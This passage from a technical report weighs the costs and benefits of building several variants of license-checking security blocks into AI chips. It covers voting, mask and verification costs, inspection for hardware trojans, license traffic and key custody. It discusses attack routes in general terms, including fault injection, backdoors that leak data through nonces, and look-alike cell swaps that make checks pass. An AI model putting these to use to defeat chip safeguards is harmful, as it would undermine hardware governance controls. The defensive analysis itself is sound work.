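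A chip could also use voting. Suppose three of the five designs guard each path, and the path opens if any two accept their licenses. Breaking one design then doesn't open any path, and all paths still work if one design wrongly rejects valid licenses. With two guards in series, the same fault would block 40% of the paths. But breaking two designs would open 30% of the paths under voting, compared with 10% for two guards in series, and the voting circuit would be another target for circuit edits.

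The lanes still all calculate the same control laws, the rules that turn the pilot's movements into commands, so using different processors would not correct a mistake in those rules.

### Applying safety methods to an attacker

Hitt and Mulcare (2001) wrote in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* that common-mode failures had replaced physical hardware faults as the main threat to safety-critical systems. They distinguish between a physical fault that disables all similar copies, a design mistake repeated in every copy, and a fault that spreads from one part to others. A designer of security blocks can look for all three, but their classification leaves out intentional faults. According to Analog Devices, the only security guidance in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 as of 2018 was a reference to the IEC 62443 standards, which seem to be aimed at equipment larger than a single chip.

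Searching for shared parts, physical separation and separate power wiring also help against an attacker. The failure rates for random faults don't predict how often an attack will succeed, because even if only a quarter of random faults affect both copies of a circuit, an attacker can look for one that does and cause it every time. A fixed delay of two cycles helps less against an attacker than against accidents, because the attacker can learn the delay and time two disturbances to match. Petrie's randomly timed checks are a better defense, although the attacks on the RP2350 showed that side-channel measurements can reveal random delays.

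Safety engineers often put the last line of defense outside the chip, where a fault inside is less likely to disable it. Texas Instruments recommends an external watchdog, a circuit that raises an alarm if the processor stops working properly. An internal watchdog can't reliably monitor the reset signals because those signals also affect it. Analog Devices reports that some safety assessors insist on external power monitors as well. External monitors would not work for a stolen AI chip, because the thief controls the circuit board and could disconnect or replace them. The monitors have to be on the chip, even though they then share a clock, power supply and factory with the blocks they protect.

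## What each additional variant costs

Engineers have to design and check a new variant once, the factory has to make and test it on every chip, and the authorizer has to issue licenses for it until the last chip goes out of use. The added cost is roughly

Added cost = V × E + S × M + N × p + L × q

where V is the number of added variants, E the engineering cost of each, S the number of added mask sets, M the price of a mask set, N the number of chips, p the added cost per chip, L the number of licenses, and q the cost of issuing one. The area of the blocks, probably around 1% of the chip, is part of p. No published chip design contains several variants of a security block, so the engineering costs below are estimates, and the evidence about checking and inspection comes from other chips.

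### Masks and design

The factory prints everything on a chip from one set of masks, so if five variants share a chip, the same masks hold all five and S is zero. If a chip maker wants different batches to have different variants, so that a map of one batch is useless on the next, it needs new masks for each batch.

Reliable mask prices are hard to find. A panelist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* says nobody knows what the most advanced masks cost, since chip makers produce most of them in-house. The component seller VBsemi, a weak source, repeats estimates from the consultancy IBS that a mask set costs about $5 million at 16/14 nm and $15 million at 7 nm. Masks for newer chips probably cost more. A $15 million set adds $15 to the cost of each chip if a million chips share it, but $1,500 if every batch of 10,000 needs its own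 set.

Batches that differ only in their keys would be cheaper. Petrie recommends giving each batch its own key and fixing the public key in the circuit at manufacture, so each batch needs at least one new mask. The chip maker may have to buy that mask anyway. Masks used with extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the smallest features, wear out sooner than older types, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*. If the key is on one of those masks, each replacement could carry a new key.

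Published design costs for whole chips are high and probably inflated. IBS estimates that a fairly large 2 nm chip costs $725 million to design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. That total applies to a company that starts with no designs of its own, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. IBS also cut its estimate for a 16/14 nm chip from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*, which suggests that a similar correction would reduce IBS's $542 million estimate for a 5 nm chip to about $280 million.

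A security block is a tiny part of such a project. An old University of Cambridge teaching page puts the cost of a hardware engineer at $250,000 a year. If a new layout takes one engineer half a year, it costs $125,000. If a new signature verifier takes ten engineer-years, including verification, and an outside security evaluation costs $1 million, the total is $3.5 million. Two new algorithms would add $7 million, or 2.5% of a $280 million project. Even if the true costs are three times these guesses, one extra mask set would still cost more than one extra algorithm.

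### Layout, timing and production test

The amount of physical design work depends on how the variants are arranged. Designers save a great deal of work by laying out a chip's processing unit once and repeating it. They can still do this if every unit contains all five variants in the same places. If each unit depends on a different pair of the five, there are ten kinds of unit. Engineers must then check ten layouts for spacing, power supply and signal timing, at every combination of voltage and temperature at which the chip may run. They may also have to slow the whole chip's clock to suit the slowest of the ten.

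Designers could instead reserve a slot in the unit with a fixed size and fixed connection points, and fill it with a different variant each time. But the slot would have to fit the largest variant, and it would separate the checking transistors from the working ones, and Petrie wants them side by side.

Every finished chip also goes through a production test. The usual method links the circuit's registers into scan chains, through which a test machine loads values and reads back the results. A new layout of the same netlist can reuse most of the test values, but a new netlist needs its own. Scan chains must not reach the secrets in an AES or stored-secret block, so designers have to test the memory that holds those secrets another way.

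Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025), in *CATCH*, a cost model for chips made of several pieces of silicon, calculate the recurring cost of a usable piece as

Cost per good die = (manufacturing + testing) / share that passes

Suppose a die costs $500 to make and $50 to test, and 80% pass. Each good die then costs $687.50, and an extra $2 of testing per die raises that by $2.50. This is small compared with the price of an AI chip, but some variants need more time on the test machine. If 2,000 of a chip's blocks each store 10,000 random bits, about 10 million antifuses need a pulse. Pulsing them one at a time, at an assumed 10 microseconds each, takes 100 seconds per chip. Programming the keys for 2,000 AES blocks the same way would take less than three seconds.

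### Functional verification

Functional verification, which checks that a design works as intended before it is manufactured, takes about half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. The study surveyed 604 people, 320 of whom worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs. Most of their projects were behind schedule.

*The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, by Harry Foster of Siemens EDA, reports that only 5% of participants working on custom chips had a first version good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives the figure as 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022, but the survey has recruited participants differently since 2024, so the older numbers are less comparable. Siemens sells verification software and benefits if the problem looks serious. Still, many participants work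 on processors and AI accelerators, the kind of chip that would contain security blocks. Foster names logic errors as a major cause of new versions, alongside firmware, power, timing and security problems, and does not blame the decline on any one of them.

If a chip needs a second version anyway, its designers can repair a faulty variant in that version. Each version needs at least some new masks, as SemiAnalysis explains in *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022). Intel first switched on its Sapphire Rapids server chip in June 2020 and was still revising the design two years later.

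Early chips reveal some flaws much more readily than others. If a block rejects valid licenses, people notice as soon as they try to use the chip. But a block that accepts forged licenses works perfectly in normal use, because nobody sends it a forgery, so engineers have to look for this kind of flaw on purpose in every variant.

Sharing tests among the variants can save work. The rule that the allowance must never rise without a valid license applies to every variant, so one set of tests could cover them all. But a mistake that the shared tests miss, such as letting a counter roll over, could get through in every variant.

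Engineers would also have to test the variants together, as well as separately. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that every block can be correct, and every formal proof can pass, while the product still fails because of how its parts interact. Five variants make ten pairs to check for interference, and ten variants make 45. For example, engineers would have to confirm that the counter blocks can still write their antifuses while thousands of other blocks draw power to check signatures.

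### What AI-assisted verification had shown by 2026

AI tools could make it cheaper to repeat this work for each variant. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI beyond trials, but only 9.0% call it broadly integrated into their verification work. Participants mainly use it to find the causes of errors, write tests and analyze which parts of a design the tests cover. The main obstacles are difficulty fitting AI into existing tools, poor data and lack of trust, not cost. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning methods, and its results don't show how many errors the tools miss.

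*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an automated system on the module that passes configuration requests to the rest of NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator from Nvidia. The system listed what needed protection, chose a likely weakness, wrote 31 test requests and ran them in simulation. Thirty reached their targets with no check on whether the sender had permission. The other went to an unused address, where nothing recorded its arrival.

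This weakness wasn't hard to find, since the requests have no field that could identify a privileged sender. The module may also be safe in a chip that filters requests before they reach it. The case study shows that AI can carry out the routine steps from a list of threats to a finished simulation, but not that it would notice a subtle mistake in a signature verifier. Hasan and colleagues insist that engineers confirm AI output with simulation and formal proofs.

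Using the same AI system on every variant could also create a shared weakness. The coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested repeated each other's mistakes, and an AI reviewer might likewise miss the same mistake in several designs.

### Blocks that refuse valid licenses

Each variant adds a way for the chip to fail its legitimate owner. If every variant has a 1% chance of a flaw that blocks valid licenses, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one of five has such a flaw is

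1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

If we assume that each variant has a 1% chance of a flaw that survives all testing, and that flaws occur independently, the chance of at least one flaw is 4.9% with five variants and 9.6% with ten. Every chip of the model would have the flaw, so the chip maker would face a failed product rather than a few returns. If the flaws have a common cause, the chance of at least one is lower, but several variants are more likely to fail together.

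How much of the chip a flaw stops depends on how the variants are arranged. With five variants and one guard per path, a single flawed variant stops a fifth of the paths. The average loss is 1% of paths, the same as for a chip with one design and a 1% chance of losing everything. With two guards in series, the average loss doubles to about 2%. If every processing unit needs all five variants, the chance of losing the whole chip is 4.9%.

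Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use and expects ordinary chip-design methods to control the risk. But nobody can patch a finished block. A manufacturer could add a fuse that disables a faulty variant, but the fuse would give attackers a new way to switch off the check. Some flaws would be harmless. For example, if a verifier randomly rejected one in a thousand valid signatures, the block could generate a new nonce and try again.

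Two of the additional designs also limit the number of restarts. Over five years, the counter block allows 174, about one every ten days, and the stored-secret block allows 40, about one every six or seven weeks. An owner who restarts the chips more often, or keeps them for a sixth year, will lose these blocks even if they work perfectly.

### Backdoors in the added variants

Someone involved in the design might plant a backdoor in one variant. If the backdoor only lets an attacker unlock that variant, the others still protect their share of the chip. But a backdoor that disables the chip or leaks data may only need to be in one variant, so adding variants raises the risk. Using separate teams, tools and suppliers to keep mistakes independent also gives more people an opportunity to plant a backdoor.

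A malicious block could leak the owner's data through its nonces. Encrypted data looks like random bits, so if the block sent a piece of it in place of a random nonce, neither the owner nor the authorizer could tell. If one variant has 2,000 blocks and each sends 16 bytes twice a day, a chip could leak 64 kilobytes a day, or 117 megabytes over five years. That is far too little for a large AI model but enough for many passwords and encryption keys. Petrie mentions that nonce output may worry the owners of data centers that have no outside connection. The counter block avoids the problem because the owner can predict every bit of its nonce and notice any change.

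A factory could also add a backdoor to a design that has none, and each layout may offer different places to put one. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, totaling 23 chip designers, tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the best-protected layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. Designers would have to repeat this work for every variant, because protecting one layout does not protect another.

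### Inspecting finished chips

Endres Puschner and colleagues tested how well inspectors can find such changes by taking a chip apart and photographing it (*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). They had the design files and finished examples of four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. They couldn't alter the chips, so they altered the design files instead, then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They found 37 of 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells (ready-made gates). All three misses were on the 28 nm chip.

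*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the images and compares results for 24 replaced cells, six per chip. The other 16 changes were probably of different kinds. The original method found 21 of the 24 replaced cells. The three it missed were half of those on the 28 nm chip, which also produced 343 of the 496 false alarms.

Their own method compares the positions of vias, the small vertical connections between layers, with the average across up to 50 copies of the same cell. It found all 24 replacements. It gave 91 false alarms on the 28 nm chip but more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where bright spots in the images looked like vias. Analyzing the 28 nm chip took roughly 26 hours on a laptop, including two to four hours of manual review, compared with about five hours for the 90 nm chip. These times exclude preparing the chips and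 taking several thousand images. A single speck of dust in an image can hide a whole row of cells.

Some cells look the same in these images but do opposite things. Dorschel and colleagues found five such pairs in the 28 nm library. In a simulated processor, swapping just two cells for their look-alikes gave every program full access to the system, and a few swaps in a security block might likewise make a check always pass. The defense is to leave out the nine cell types involved, which increased the area of the 28 nm design by only 0.013%. If variants use different cell libraries, engineers have to repeat this analysis for each library.

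An AI chip would be much more work to inspect than these test chips. Ten thousand verifiers of about 16,000 gate equivalents each would have up to 160 million cells. At the original study's false-alarm rate, inspectors would have to look at about 53,000 suspicious cells, which would take nearly 900 hours at one per minute. The false-alarm rate could well be higher on a 4 nm chip.

Repetition makes inspection easier, because copies of a block should look alike and an altered copy stands out. With five layouts across 10,000 blocks, inspectors can still compare 2,000 copies of each. If every block had its own layout, they would have no copies to compare and would need 10,000 reference layouts.

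Inspectors would also have to trust the design files they use as references. Imaging shows only whether a chip matches those files, so it would miss a backdoor that is in both. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the files are trustworthy. For security blocks, inspectors would have to confirm that every layout matches a netlist they have reviewed, and people would have to read the RTL design of every independently written variant.

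Inspectors must destroy more chips when variants use separate mask sets, but not when variants share a chip. If a factory had tampered with 1% of the chips from one mask set, inspectors would need a random sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding a tampered chip, assuming they could recognize it. The same chance for each of five mask sets would require 1,495 chips.

### License traffic

The table shows how much license data 10,000 blocks need each time they renew their allowances, if all of them use the same kind of license. The last column is for a data center with 10,000 such chips.

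| License | One chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits of a stored secret | 0.07 MB | 0.7 GB |
| AES | 0.16 MB | 1.6 GB |
| ECDSA, 256-bit curve | 0.64 MB | 6.4 GB |
| LMS | 14.5 MB | 145 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 24 MB | 242 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 79 MB | 786 GB |

Even the largest amount of data would fit on one ordinary storage drive. The delay after a power failure is a bigger problem, because the failure resets every allowance to zero. The SLH-DSA licenses would take an hour and 45 minutes to arrive over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

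The authorizer also has to produce the signatures. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, at two licenses per block per day, would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 per second.

One signature can cover many nonces if the authorizer combines them in a hash tree. It hashes the nonces in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, and signs that value. Ten thousand nonces need 14 levels. Each block receives the signature and 14 hashes (448 bytes of hashes if each is 32 bytes) and uses them to check that its own nonce is in the tree. The chip's delivery circuit can calculate these hashes, so only one signature per chip has to come from outside. For SLH-DSA, that reduces the incoming data from 79 megabytes to less than 8 kilobytes.

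The authorizer must still receive every nonce and build the tree itself, because an owner who calculated the value to be signed could secretly include nonces from unlicensed chips. The method also reduces the number of LMS trees needed, the largest of which can sign only 33.6 million messages. With one signature per chip, a million chips would need about 109 of these LMS trees over five years, compared with about 1.09 million with one signature per block. The earlier figure of 109,000 trees assumed 1,000 blocks per chip instead of 10,000. But if all variants used the same hash tree, a broken hash function or a mistake in the tree-checking code could compromise every variant, so each would need its own tree, preferably with its own hash function.

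### Keys for the life of the chips

The authorizer has to keep each variant's keys safe and available until the last chip retires. If a chip maker sells a model for three years and customers use each chip for five, the authorizer has to do this for eight years. Suppose a separate organization holds the keys for each variant and employs ten people at $250,000 a year each. Each organization would spend $20 million over the eight years, nearly six times the estimated cost of designing a new algorithm. A single organization could manage the keys for all the variants for much less, but one break-in might then expose all of them.

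Losing a key locks all the blocks that depend on it, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. For designs with stored secrets, each backup is another copy that someone could steal. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block had its own 10,000-bit secret, the list of secrets would take up 12.5 terabytes.

LMS makes backups risky in another way. If the authorizer restores an old backup, it loses the record of the one-time keys it has used since. SLH-DSA needs no such record, which may justify its larger signatures, especially if one signature covers a whole chip.

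### Cost compared with coverage

The engineering costs in this table are rough estimates. They assume that the variants share a chip and need no extra masks.

| | New layout | New signature algorithm | New security assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | About $0.1 million | About $3.5 million | About $1 million for the counter block, up to $5 million for a masked AES block |
| Added work per chip | Almost none | New test values | Writing and testing antifuses |
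| Added work for the authorizer | None | Another key and often larger licenses | A count for each block, or a list of secrets |
| Failures it can contain | Reuse of exact positions in circuit edits and laser attacks; some mild voltage disturbances | A broken algorithm; a stolen key, if each algorithm has its own keyholder; some coding mistakes | Repeated random numbers (counter block); forged signatures (AES and stored-secret blocks) |
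| Failures it leaves | Forged licenses and all errors in the RTL design | Repeated random numbers and shared allowance code | Shared allowance code, plus failures of the new part |

A new layout adds little to development costs because it changes so little. It is worth having if the design software produces it with little extra work, but a chip maker with a limited verification budget would get more from a second algorithm.

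The counter block is probably the best value of the additional designs. It can reuse the ECDSA verifier, stores no secret, can't hide data in its nonces, and keeps working if every random number generator on the chip fails. Its cost depends largely on how often owners restart their chips. If it shares the ECDSA verifier, a forger who can open the main block can open it too. Using a hash-based verifier instead would protect against both this forgery and random number generator failure, but it would make licenses larger and add another design to verify.
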